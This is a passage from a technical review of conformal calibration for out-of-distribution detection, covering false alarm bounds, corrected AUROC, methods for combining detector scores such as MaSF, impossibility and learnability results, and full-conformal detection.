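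The table compares the bounds by their effective level, the level at which an ordinary marginal test would use the same threshold. These levels are calculated from the formulas for a nominal level of 5% and 95% confidence. The Monte Carlo entries rely on the fact that the Monte Carlo bound is never looser than the Simes bound for small p-values, and on Bates and colleagues' finding that it behaves much like the asymptotic bound in large calibration sets.

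| Method | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cut-off, target fixed in advance | 3.9% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| DKWM | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Simes | 3.2% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Asymptotic | 3.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Monte Carlo | at least 3.2% | close to 4.3% | close to 4.8% |

With 1,000 images, the freedom to choose the threshold later lowers the effective level from 3.9% to about 3.2%. An owner who knows the target in advance should therefore use the exact binomial cut-off, which keeps the level at 3.9%. Monte Carlo is the best default for everyone else.

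With a few hundred or a thousand images, Simes is a good substitute, especially when the threshold will be very strict, and it needs no simulation. But its effective level never rises above about 3.6%, however many images the owner adds. The asymptotic bound is suitable for sets so large that simulation is slow. DKWM is hard to recommend for this job because it needs about 780 images to raise any alarm at a 5% level, while Simes needs about 120. Once the set is large enough for DKWM to overtake Simes, the asymptotic bound is better than either.

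### A check on real images

Novello and colleagues tested the Beta distribution on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers that includes more than 530,000 extra images. They treated the extra images as in-distribution and split them into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they applied a 10% cut-off to the conformal p-values and measured the false alarm rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images, enough to keep the measurement error small.

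The theory predicts a Beta(1000, 9001) distribution, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. When Novello and colleagues fitted a Beta distribution to the 53 measured rates, its parameters were very close to the predicted ones. This is good evidence for the centre and width of the distribution, but weaker evidence for the tail, because only two or three of 53 sets should fall in the worst 5%. The calibration and test images also came from the same collection, which is the most favourable case for the independence assumption.

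### Correcting benchmark scores

Published comparisons of detectors have the same weakness, because researchers estimate false alarm rates from a finite test set. AUROC, for example, is the area under a curve that plots power against the false alarm rate as the threshold varies. If the test set happens to contain unusually few high-scoring in-distribution images, the measured false alarm rates are too low and the area is too large.

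Novello and colleagues propose a conformal AUROC. They replace every measured false alarm rate with its simultaneous upper bound, leave the power as measured, and recompute the area under the ROC curve. The bound has to be simultaneous because the curve uses all thresholds. They applied the Monte Carlo version of the bound, with 99% confidence, to 18 detectors from the OpenOOD benchmark. The table shows the detector with the highest AUROC in each of the six comparisons.

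| In-distribution set | Outliers | Best detector | AUROC | Conformal AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | KNN | 90.7% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | VIM | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | near | MLS | 81.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | KNN | 82.3% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet-200 | near | TempScale | 83.7% | 82.2% |
| ImageNet-200 | far | ASH | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The correction lowered measured performance by between 0.8 and 2.0 points across all the detectors. The drop was slightly smaller at 95% confidence, where KNN on near outliers for CIFAR-10 fell to 89.9% instead of 89.7%. The correction also raised the false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, typically by 2 to 3 points at 99% confidence. For KNN in the same comparison, that rate rose from 34.5% to 36.7%.

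Novello and colleagues consider a correction of a point or two important because new detectors often beat old ones by a fraction of a point. Such small leads can still be real. Every detector in a comparison is tested on the same images, so an unlucky test set tends to lower all their scores, and the correction lowers them by similar amounts. The best detector stayed first after the correction in all six comparisons. Checking whether a small lead is real would require estimating the uncertainty of the difference between two detectors' scores, which the conformal AUROC doesn't do. It also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from measuring power on a finite sample of outliers.

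The correction is much larger when data are scarce. Novello and colleagues repeated the exercise at 95% confidence on ADBench, a collection of anomaly detection datasets that are mostly far smaller. For isolation forest, a detector built from random decision trees, the correction lowered AUROC from 78% to 72% on the donors dataset and from 70% to 54% on Hepatitis. Guessing would give an AUROC of 50%, so the Hepatitis test set is too small to show with 95% confidence that the detector is much better than guessing.

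## Combining several scores in one test

Calibration controls the false alarm rate of any frozen score, but it doesn't help the owner choose which score to freeze. Distance in feature space and class probability may each catch outliers that the other misses, and without outliers to test on, the owner can't tell which score will be needed. Haroush and colleagues point out that no single test can be the most powerful against every kind of outlier, so they suggest combining several specialised detectors. Reehorst and Schniter (2025) do this with scores from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image similar representations.

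### Why adding the scores up can fail

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of their 2022 paper, gives a simple example with two scores. On in-distribution inputs, the scores are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution. Adding the scores, the obvious way to combine them, fails if outliers raise one score by 1 and lower the other by 1, because the sum then has the same distribution for outliers as for in-distribution inputs. A test of the sum at a 5% false alarm rate therefore detects only 5% of outliers.

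Their alternative is to test each score separately and raise an alarm if either p-value is at most α/2 or if both are at most α. The table gives the power at a 5% false alarm rate, using larger shifts than theirs to match the running example.

| Average scores of outliers | First score alone | Sum of the scores | Separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 64% | 88% | 78% |
| 2 and 0 | 64% | 41% | 53% |
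| 0 and 2 | 5% | 41% | 53% |
| 2 and −2 | 64% | 5% | 52% |

The sum is best when outliers raise both scores, and the first score alone is best when outliers raise only that score. The separate tests are never best when outliers raise the first score, but their power is at least 52% in all four rows.

Magesh and colleagues write that the separate tests have a minimum power against every alternative, but the minimum they derive is the power of the better score tested at α/2, which can be close to zero. For example, if outliers lowered both scores by 2, the separate tests would almost never raise an alarm.

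### Turning several p-values into one

The separate tests need stricter cut-offs because each one adds its own false alarms. If K independent tests each have a false alarm rate of α, the chance that at least one raises an alarm on an in-distribution input is:

1 − (1 − α)^K

Testing 11 independent scores, each at a false alarm rate α of 5%, gives a 43% chance of at least one false alarm on an in-distribution input. Scores computed from the same input are rarely independent, and the overall rate is lower when their false alarms overlap. If all 11 scores are identical, it stays at 5%. For K scores, the overall rate can never exceed Kα, however the scores depend on one another, so testing each score at α/K (the Bonferroni correction) always keeps the overall rate at or below α.

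Two other classical methods use all the p-values, not just the smallest. Write q₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ q₍ₘ₎ for m p-values in increasing order. The statistics are:

Simes = the smallest value of (m/i) × q₍ᵢ₎ over i = 1, …, m

Fisher = −2 × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₘ)

If the p-values are independent and uniform, the Simes statistic is itself a valid p-value. Under the same conditions, the Fisher statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. *CODiT* (2022), which detects outliers in time series, gives the resulting p-value as a formula. With t for the product of the p-values:

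p = t × Σ_{i=0}^{m−1} (−ln t)^i / i!

Haroush and colleagues explain that Simes works best when a few p-values are very small, and Fisher when many are moderately small. Two sets of five p-values illustrate this:

| Five p-values | Simes | Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 1.1% |

At a 5% target, only Simes raises an alarm in the first row and only Fisher in the second.

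Fisher's chi-square formula can give far too many false alarms when the p-values are dependent. If five scores were identical, it would count the same evidence five times and give a false alarm rate of 16% at a 5% target. (Bates and colleagues show that shared calibration data also breaks Fisher's test when it combines p-values from many inputs.) To avoid the problem, one can either calibrate the combined statistic as a new score or make the cut-offs strict enough for any dependence.

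### MaSF: calibrating the combined statistic

Haroush and colleagues take the first approach in a detector called MaSF, short for Max-Simes-Fisher. It looks at every convolutional and fully connected layer of an image network. Each convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel turns the image into a grid of numbers that records how strongly one feature appears at each position. For a given class c, MaSF works as follows:

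1. Take the largest number in each channel's grid.
2. Compare it with the same channel's maxima on training images of class c. This gives a p-value for each channel, which is small if the maximum is unusually high or unusually low.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer using the Simes statistic.
4. Combine the layers' Simes statistics using the Fisher statistic.
5. Rank the result among the Fisher statistics of held-out images of class c to obtain a conformal p-value.

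Only the last step has to produce a valid p-value. Once the training images have fixed steps 1 to 4, these steps turn any image into a single number, so the ranking argument for split conformal inference applies. The detector never uses the chi-square formula, so it doesn't matter that neighbouring layers give similar p-values. The p-values in step 2 can even come from images the network was trained on. This may distort the combined score, but it does so in the same way for held-out and new images.

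Dependence between scores can still reduce the test's power. Haroush and colleagues find that strong correlations between layers increase the variance of the Fisher statistic, which makes outliers harder to separate from in-distribution images.

The printed algorithm has two errors. It takes the maximum in the Simes step, although the paper's own definition correctly takes the minimum. It also computes the final p-value as one minus a fraction whose numerator already includes the +1 correction, so an image that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets a p-value of zero. With 800 calibration images per class, this gives a false alarm rate of 5.1% instead of 5%. The standard conformal formula avoids this second error.

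### How well MaSF worked

Haroush and colleagues, who published MaSF at ICLR in 2022, tested it on small images with networks common at the time. They trained a DenseNet and a ResNet-34 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested each trained network on three outlier sets, for 18 comparisons in total. The table shows each detector's power at a 5% false alarm rate. None of the detectors used real outliers for tuning. ResFlow extends the Mahalanobis detector with a learned model of the features, and GRAM checks whether correlations between channels stay within the range found in training.

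| Detector | Average power | Lowest power |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 47% | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| ResFlow, tuned on adversarial images | 89.6% | 48.9% |
| GRAM | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

MaSF beat GRAM in 12 of the 18 comparisons and tied in one. It was also about 35 times faster to compute. Most of its power came from using many layers, since the best single-layer version had an average power of only 64.7%.

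These results don't test the guarantee. To match the other detectors' procedure, Haroush and colleagues estimated all of MaSF's null distributions from the network's training images, including the one in step 5. They acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. They then set every detector's threshold on the in-distribution test images so that exactly 5% of them raised an alarm. This makes the comparison of power fair, but it can't show whether a p-value cut-off of 5% would have produced 5% false alarms.

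An appendix reports results of the valid procedure on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each class, Haroush and colleagues used 800 held-out images for the final calibration and another 200 to check the p-values. They omitted CIFAR-100 because it had too few held-out images. In their plots, the p-values were close to uniform, as the theory predicts. With only 200 images per class for the check, though, an observed false alarm rate can easily be 2 or 3 percentage points away from a true rate of 5%.

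The average power in the appendix was 98.1% over 12 comparisons, higher than the headline figure of 96.4% only because the appendix leaves out the difficult CIFAR-100 comparisons. The version calibrated on training images also averaged 98.1% on the same 12 comparisons, so valid calibration caused almost no loss of power.

MaSF's design depended somewhat on outliers. Haroush and colleagues compared eight ways of combining the maximum or mean of each channel with Simes and Fisher, and chose the best using the same 18 comparisons. This probably inflates MaSF's results only slightly, because two of the other seven averaged 95.3%, still above GRAM.

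Outliers that resemble the known classes are a more serious weakness. The researchers tested CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-100 images and the reverse. On average, the plain class probability caught 27.6% of these outliers, while a weighted version of MaSF caught 17.3% with 5% of the total weight on the final layer and 23.2% with 25%. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which are much the same in both datasets, so their p-values mostly add noise. But the higher weight lowered average power on the original 18 comparisons to 94.2%, and an owner without outliers to test on can't know which weight will work better.

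### Testing one class or all of them

MaSF produces a separate p-value for every class, because an image may be ordinary for a cat but very unusual for a lorry. The true class of a new image is unknown, so the owner must choose which p-value to use.

The safe choice is the largest. An in-distribution image belongs to some true class y, and its p-value for that class is at most α with probability at most α. The largest p-value can't be smaller than this one, so:

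Pr(largest p-value ≤ α) ≤ Pr(p-value for class y ≤ α) ≤ α

The detector raises an alarm only if the image looks unusual for every class. The bound on the average false alarm rate holds within each class as well as overall, so a high rate in a rare class can't be offset by low rates in common ones. But the detector misses an outlier that resembles any one class, and the calibration images have to be divided among the classes. If the owner's 1,000 images were spread evenly over 100 classes, each class would have ten, fewer than the 19 needed to raise any alarm at a 5% target.

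Using only the p-value for the predicted class is faster and may catch more outliers, but it can increase false alarms. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the detector compares the cat with dogs and may well flag it. Haroush and colleagues' bound on the false alarm rate for this method allows for the detector flagging every misclassified image, so it is higher than the target α. The bound is α × Pr(prediction correct) + Pr(prediction wrong). With a 95% accurate network and α = 5%, it is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 9.75%.

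The proof has a small gap. It assumes that correctly classified images have a false alarm rate of at most α, but the calibration guarantee applies to all images of a class together. If the 5% of images with the highest scores were all correctly classified, they would contribute 5% to the overall false alarm rate, not 4.75%. The bound that always holds is α + Pr(prediction wrong), which is 10% here. In practice, correctly classified images usually look more typical of their class than misclassified ones, so the published bound will probably hold too.

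The owner can avoid the penalty by changing the calibration. For every held-out image, the detector computes steps 1 to 4 for the class that the network predicts, whether or not the prediction is right. It does the same for a new image and ranks the result among all 1,000 held-out results. The Fisher statistic for the predicted class is then a frozen score like any other, so the ordinary 5% bound applies. Misclassified images may still cause more than their share of false alarms, but the 5% bound now covers those alarms too.

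### Correcting for any dependence

Magesh and colleagues keep the scores separate. Each of the K scores gets its own conformal p-value, computed from the same n calibration images. The detector sorts them into increasing order and raises an alarm if, for at least one i from 1 to K:

q₍ᵢ₎ ≤ iα / (K × C(K)),  where C(K) = (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Without C(K), this would be the cut-off of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses. Raising an alarm when at least one p-value passes that cut-off is the same as testing whether the Simes statistic is at most α. Including C(K) makes the test stricter by requiring the Simes statistic to be at most α/C(K).

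The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for any dependence between the scores. With two scores it is 1.5, and a contrived example shows that no smaller value would guarantee the target false alarm rate. Suppose the two p-values are never both below 2.5%, but whenever one is between 2.5% and 5%, so is the other. At a 5% target, the uncorrected rule raises an alarm if the first p-value is below 2.5%, the second is below 2.5%, or both are between 2.5% and 5%. Each of these happens for 2.5% of in-distribution inputs, so the false alarm rate is 7.5%, or 1.5 times the target.

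The factor 1 + ε accounts for random variation in the calibration set. (This ε is unrelated to the perturbation size in ODIN.) It gives the rule a calibration-conditional guarantee, which may fail for a share δ of calibration sets. The proof has four steps. Let αⱼ = jα/(K × C(K)) be the j-th cut-off, and let rᵢⱼ be the probability, given the calibration set drawn, that score i gives an in-distribution input a p-value of at most αⱼ.

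1. Each rᵢⱼ follows a Beta distribution with a mean of at most αⱼ, as for a single score. If n is large enough, all K² of them are below (1 + ε)αⱼ with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. When the detector raises an alarm, divide the alarm equally among the p-values that the procedure rejects. If one of these lies between αⱼ₋₁ and αⱼ, the procedure must have rejected at least j p-values, so this one's share is at most 1/j.
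3. Adding up the shares bounds the false alarm rate, with rᵢ₀ = 0:

false alarm rate ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/j) × (rᵢⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₋₁)

4. Rearranging the sum gives every rᵢⱼ a positive weight, so replacing each with its upper limit (1 + ε)αⱼ can only increase the total. The total is then exactly α, because C(K) cancels the harmonic sum and the factor 1 + ε.

To check whether n is large enough, let aⱼ be (n + 1)αⱼ rounded down. The condition is that, for every j:

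Pr(B ≤ (1 + ε) × aⱼ/(n + 1)) ≥ 1 − δ/K²,  where B follows the Beta(aⱼ, n + 1 − aⱼ) distribution

For the owner's 1,000 images, two scores, a 5% target and an ε of 1, this holds with a δ of about 4%. A smaller ε makes the cut-offs less strict but requires more calibration images.

### How well the corrected tests worked

Magesh and colleagues tested their rule in 2023 on a benchmark similar to MaSF's. For a ResNet-34, they combined 11 scores: Mahalanobis distances from five layers, GRAM scores from five layers and an energy score. For a DenseNet, they used four layers, which gave nine scores. The table gives the range of power across four outlier sets for networks trained on CIFAR-10, at a 10% false alarm rate.

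| Method | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8–91.0% | 82.8–93.0% |
| GRAM, summed over layers | 92.3–96.0% | 80.0–90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2–81.2% | 42.4–96.9% |
| Majority vote of all scores | 81.1–91.3% | 81.0–83.8% |
| Bonferroni, all scores | 95.9–97.0% | 91.1–96.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg-type rule, all scores | 97.0–98.0% | 94.6–97.8% |

The combined test was much more consistent than any single score. On the DenseNet, the energy score caught 96.9% of LSUN scenes but only 42.4% of house numbers, while the combined test caught at least 94.6% of every set. Which layers were useful also depended on the outliers. On the ResNet, the fourth layer was the most useful for house numbers, while the Mahalanobis distances from the second, third and fifth layers were useful for the other sets. The majority vote did poorly because it requires at least half of the scores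 to be high.

Adding more scores didn't always help. On the DenseNet, combining Mahalanobis distances and energy worked better without the GRAM scores than with them on three of the four outlier sets, by less than one percentage point each. Results varied more for CIFAR-100, where the combination of Mahalanobis and GRAM scores had a power between 70.8% and 99.9%. The lowest power was for a DenseNet with house numbers as the outliers, where GRAM alone had a power of 77.9%.

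At the same actual false alarm rate, C(K) has no effect on power, because it rescales the Simes statistic without changing the ranking of inputs. The table's comparison with Bonferroni therefore shows that the Simes statistic ranks these inputs slightly better than the smallest p-value does, but not that the corrected cut-offs catch more outliers. For a given ε and 11 scores, the corrected rule is about three times as strict as Bonferroni when only one score is high, and becomes more lenient only when at least four are.

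### Had the networks seen the calibration images?

The theorem requires calibration images that the network and the scores have not been fitted to. Magesh and colleagues took 5,000 calibration images from the training set and used 45,000 others to compute the fitted parts of the scores, which are the class averages and GRAM ranges. But they used pre-trained networks and do not say whether the networks' training excluded the 5,000 calibration images.

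The networks that Magesh and colleagues used were probably trained on the whole training set, as public networks of this kind usually are. For example, Lee and colleagues' code for the *deep Mahalanobis detector* supplies DenseNets and ResNets already trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Magesh and colleagues don't name the source of their networks, however.

The false alarm rates they report support the same conclusion. The observed rate was well below the bound for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 but close to it for the ResNet on SVHN. With 11 scores, the harmonic sum alone is 3.02, so independent or identical scores should give a false alarm rate of no more than about a third of the target. A rate near the target would require an unusual pattern of dependence between the scores, or calibration images that score lower than fresh ones. We would expect those lower scores if the network had trained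 on the calibration images. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the guarantee, even though the observed rates stayed within the bound.

The calibration set may also have been too small. The paper doesn't state which ε the experiments used. With an ε of 1, 11 scores and a 10% target, 5,000 images are too few to meet the theorem's condition at any confidence level. The condition is stricter than necessary because it multiplies the largest failure probability by K². Adding up the individual failure probabilities instead gives a confidence of about 91%, provided the network was not trained on the images.

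### One calibrated score or K corrected tests

Magesh and colleagues criticise MaSF for having only a marginal guarantee. But MaSF produces a single final score, so the owner can get a calibration-conditional guarantee by using the stricter cut-off for single scores. The same method works for any collection of scores. The owner computes a p-value for each score from reference images, combines the p-values with Simes' or Fisher's method, and calibrates the result on separate images.

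The table compares three ways for the owner to combine two scores and guarantee, with at least 95% confidence, a false alarm rate of at most 5%. The scores are independent, as in the opening example, and outliers average 2 on one and −2 on the other. For the calibrated Simes statistic, the reference p-values come from images outside the calibration set and are assumed to be accurate.

| Method | When it raises an alarm | Average false alarm rate | Power |
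|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated Simes statistic | Simes statistic below the 39th lowest calibration value | 3.9% | 47% |
| Bonferroni, exact cut-offs | either score above its 16th highest calibration score | 3.2% | 44% |
| Magesh and colleagues' rule, ε = 1 | either score above its 8th highest, or both above their 16th highest | 1.6% | 34% |

The rule in the Bonferroni row gives each score half of the 5% target and half of the 5% chance of failure, then uses the exact binomial cut-off. This simpler rule flags every input that Magesh and colleagues' rule flags here. Their rule makes separate allowances for dependence and for calibration error, and the allowance for dependence is rarely needed in full.

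Calibrating the combined statistic is more efficient because the calibration images already reflect the dependence between the scores. If two scores nearly always agree, the null distribution of their combined statistic changes, and the threshold adjusts to it. A correction that must cover every possible dependence can't adjust in this way. Magesh and colleagues present their method as a way to combine scores as different as Mahalanobis distances and energy, but the calibrated approach can also do this, since p-values put all scores on a common scale.

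The main drawback of this method is that it needs a second set of images to compute the reference p-values. Training images can be used for this, as in MaSF. They may give some scores too much weight and lower the power, but the final calibration still controls false alarms. An owner with few images could instead rank the new image together with all the calibration images on every score, compute each image's Simes statistic from those ranks, and then rank the statistics. Like Laxhammar and Falkman's original detector, this keeps the marginal guarantee without a second set but has to repeat the ranking for every new image.

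Separate tests are easier to maintain than a combined score. The owner can see which score triggered the alarm, and can add a score later without recomputing the old ones, although this makes all the cut-offs stricter. Changing any part of a combined score requires a new calibration, with fresh images if the owner chose the change after seeing the old calibration results.

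## How many outliers the test misses

A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random has a false alarm rate of exactly 5%. It satisfies both the marginal and the calibration-conditional guarantee without any calibration images, but it is useless because it catches only 5% of outliers. Calibration limits false alarms, but detecting more than 5% of outliers depends on the score.

The random detector's one advantage over a real one is that its power is 5% against every kind of outlier. The running example's test, with a threshold of 1.645, has a power of 64% when outlier scores average 2, but it would catch only about 0.01% of outliers if their scores averaged −2.

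### Why no detector works against every outlier

Without outlier data, nobody can guarantee more than the random detector achieves. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method is sure to beat random chance unless one assumes something about which outliers are relevant. Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, give a short proof of a result of this kind, often called a no-free-lunch theorem. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector flags, and suppose that half of all inputs are outliers. Then:

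probability of a wrong decision = ½ × (1 + P(A) − Q(A))

P(A) is the false alarm rate and Q(A) is the power. The detector is no better than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, whenever Q(A) is at most P(A). Some outlier distribution Q always meets this condition, because all the outliers could be inputs that the detector accepts. In the running example, the detector would then be wrong 52.5% of the time.

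The proof fixes the detector first and then picks a Q to defeat it. A different detector might catch the same outliers easily. The proof also places no restriction on Q, which could consist entirely of ordinary in-distribution images.

A second construction defeats every threshold on a given score at once. Suppose that half of the in-distribution images at each score were taken outdoors, and let Q be the distribution of the outdoor images alone. Q differs from P, but its scores have the same distribution as P's, so every threshold has a power equal to its false alarm rate. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, because no number of scores is enough to tell Q from P.

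In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) credit this result to Zhang and colleagues and extend it by constructing two different outlier distributions with the same score distribution as P. Their proof moves probability between groups of inputs that have the same score. It requires only that different inputs share a score, over some range of scores that in-distribution inputs reach. This is almost always true when a detector reduces a whole image to one number.

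Jaziri and colleagues conclude that detectors should use many statistics instead of one, and they take theirs from the successive steps of an image-generating model. More statistics should leave fewer outlier distributions undetectable, but the same construction still produces undetectable ones unless every input has a different list of values.

An owner might not mind missing an outlier distribution of ordinary outdoor photographs, since the classifier may well label them correctly. But a score can also miss outliers that matter. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes cannot be expected to identify outliers. A network trained to separate cats from dogs learns the features that distinguish those two animals, and it may ignore features that would reveal a third. They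 see no simple fix for detectors built on such networks. Still, many of these detectors catch over 90% of some outlier sets, so the argument is a better reason to avoid relying on them than to expect them to fail.

### Which assumptions make detection learnable

These results all allow Q to be any distribution, so the usual reply is to restrict it. Seleznova and colleagues count an input as an outlier only if it lies outside the support of P, roughly the region where in-distribution inputs can occur, so the outdoor photographs no longer count as outliers. Under this definition, the ideal detector flags everything outside that region, whatever Q is.

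They also derive a condition that proves an input is an outlier. Represent each input by a feature vector, and suppose that all in-distribution vectors lie in a flat subspace, as points in a room might all lie on the floor. If the features vary continuously with the input, an input whose vector lies outside the subspace cannot come from P. The condition cannot prove that an input is in-distribution, because an outlier's vector can also lie in the subspace. If in-distribution vectors span every direction that any input's vector can reach, the method detects no outliers. In the running example, in-distribution scores can take any value, so no score can prove that an image is an outlier.

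Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask which restrictions are enough. Their learner sees samples from P and knows a family of possible pairs (P, Q), but not which pair is the true one. If π is the share of outliers among the inputs met in use, the learner tries to minimise:

risk = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate

Detection is learnable if, with enough samples, the learner can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk with high probability. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish uniform learnability, where one sample size is enough for every pair in the family, from non-uniform learnability, where the number of samples may depend on the pair and the algorithm determines when to stop sampling.

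| Assumption, in addition to P and Q never overlapping | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Outliers lie more than a known distance τ from the support of P | Yes | If the support has a known maximum width |
| P or Q has a density with no sudden jumps (Hölder continuity) | Yes | If the support has a known maximum width |
| The support of P is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
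| The support of P is convex, and P has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The top row is perhaps the most surprising. Even if no input can come from both P and Q, a finite sample fits infinitely many such pairs. An input missing from the sample could be in-distribution under one pair and an outlier under another. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no learner can keep its expected risk below π(1 − π) for every pair. If 5% of inputs are outliers, this limit is 4.75%, only slightly below the 5% risk of never raising an alarm.

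A minimum distance τ between outliers and the in-distribution support solves the problem, because the learner can accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an outlier, and its false alarm rate falls as the training examples fill the support. Hölder continuity has a similar effect, because the density must fall to zero without a jump at the edge of the support, which leaves little probability near the boundary.

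For a convex support, the natural learner accepts the smallest convex region that contains all the training examples. If almost all in-distribution inputs lie on the edge of a disc, this region is a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so the learner flags nearly every new in-distribution input. Requiring P to have a density rules this case out, because the edge then has probability zero.

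These assumptions restore learnability, but an owner with 1,000 in-distribution images can't check the one about distance. The learner must know τ in advance, and τ depends on where the outliers are. The number of examples needed to fill the support can also grow exponentially with dimension. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results don't fully explain why detectors do well on benchmarks. They suggest studying average cases, since nobody picks benchmark outliers to defeat a particular detector.

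Even if P were known perfectly, choosing a test would require some idea of what the outliers look like. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (Pournaderi, 2026) compares tests of whether a single vector comes from a fully specified distribution. One test had high power when the departure affected only a few coordinates, but lost more than 30 percentage points of power when a departure of the same overall size was spread across all of them. The classical chi-squared test had the same power in both cases, but it was well below the best tests when the departure affected only a few coordinates.

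### What each choice costs in the running example

Once we assume a distribution for the outlier scores, we can calculate the power. With outlier scores averaging 2, a threshold of t, and Z for a standard normal variable:

power = Pr(Z ≥ t − 2)

The table applies this to the ways of setting a threshold for a 5% target false alarm rate. Where the threshold varies a lot with the choice of calibration images, the table reports the average power over calibration sets.

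| Method | Threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | none | 5% |
| One score, exact 5% threshold | 1.645 | 64% |
| One score, 1,000 images, 95% confidence | about 1.76 | 59% |
| One score, 19 images, marginal guarantee | highest of the 19 | 56% |
| One score, 59 images, 95% confidence | highest of the 59 | 39% |
| 11 scores, one informative, Bonferroni | 2.61 | 27% |
| 11 scores, one informative, harmonic correction | 2.97 | 17% |
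| The same, with ε = 1 | 3.17 | 12% |

With 1,000 calibration images, the stricter cut-off reduces power only slightly. Smaller calibration sets reduce it more and make it unpredictable. With 19 images, power ranges from 22% to 83% across the middle 90% of calibration sets.

Uninformative scores increase the number of missed outliers more than anything else in the table. Each one requires a stricter cut-off on the one informative score, and the harmonic correction, which allows for any dependence between scores, makes that cut-off about three times stricter still. The bottom three rows assume exact p-values and count only alarms from the informative score. Chance alarms from the other ten would add between one and three points.

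Having only 1,000 calibration images makes this worse. The smallest possible conformal p-value is about 0.1%, and the harmonic correction requires the informative score's p-value to be at most 0.15%. Only an image that scores above all 1,000 calibration images can meet this requirement, so the average power is about 12% instead of 17%. With ε = 1, the cut-off is 0.075%, which is below the smallest possible p-value. The owner would need at least 1,328 calibration images before the informative score could raise an alarm by itself.

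Calibrating the combined Simes statistic as a single score avoids the harmonic correction and, with enough images, gives about the same power as in the Bonferroni row. But adding ten useless scores still cuts power from 64% to below 32%, so it makes sense to combine only a few scores that are likely to catch different outliers.

The table also omits the effect of splitting the data on the score. If training on fewer images lowered the average outlier score from 2 to 1.8, the power at an exact 5% threshold would fall from 64% to 56%.

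Real detectors can miss a much larger share of outliers than the one in the running example. Vishwakarma and colleagues report that thresholds that accept 95% of in-distribution inputs can miss 60% to 96% of outliers in the OpenOOD benchmark. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) report 32% to 91% in *ASAT*, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution set.

### Using all the data with full-conformal detection

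An owner can recover some power without new data by not splitting the existing data. Full-conformal detection, the approach behind Laxhammar and Falkman's original detector, trains the score on the reference images and the new input together, then ranks the new input among them all.

If the owner had only 100 images and used half for training, the threshold would be the second highest of the 50 calibration scores, and the average power in the running example would be 56%. Ranking the new image against all 100 makes the threshold the fifth highest score and raises the average power to 62%. Both figures assume scores of the same quality, but the second method also trains on twice as many images, which could improve the score and increase the gain.

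Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, extend the method to a batch of m new inputs. They point out that splitting also makes the results depend on the random split, so the same input can set off an alarm under one split and pass under another. A dishonest analyst could keep trying splits until the results looked right.

Their method gives each input an e-value instead of a p-value. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the input is in-distribution, so large values are evidence of an outlier. It reaches 20 with probability at most 5%, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. For a data-dependent threshold T and n reference inputs, an input that scores below T gets an e-value of 0, and any other input gets:

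e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of reference scores ≥ T)

With 1,000 reference images, nine of which score at or above T, a new image that reaches T has an e-value of about 100. Lee and colleagues feed these e-values into a procedure that controls the false discovery rate. The procedure works no matter how the e-values depend on one another, so the method can choose a different type of model for each new input. Lee and colleagues show that choosing this way with p-values can break the guarantee.

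The extra power requires more computation. The owner can train one score for the whole batch or a separate score for each new input. If training a network takes an hour, separate scores for 1,000 inputs would take 1,000 hours. Even a shared score needs retraining for every batch. Lee and colleagues report higher power than existing methods, including when reference data are scarce. Their tests include a dataset of ordinary and malicious prompts for language models. For a large image network, the method is probably practical only if the network stays fixed and the owner retrains a small model on its features.

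### Learning from an unlabelled batch with AdaDetect

Full-conformal detection makes better use of in-distribution data, but by itself it doesn't tell the owner what the outliers look like. A batch of inputs collected in use may contain that information even if nobody has labelled it. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, exploit this in a method called AdaDetect:

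1. Split the in-distribution data into a training part and a calibration set.
2. Mix the calibration set with the unlabelled batch.
3. Train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixture.
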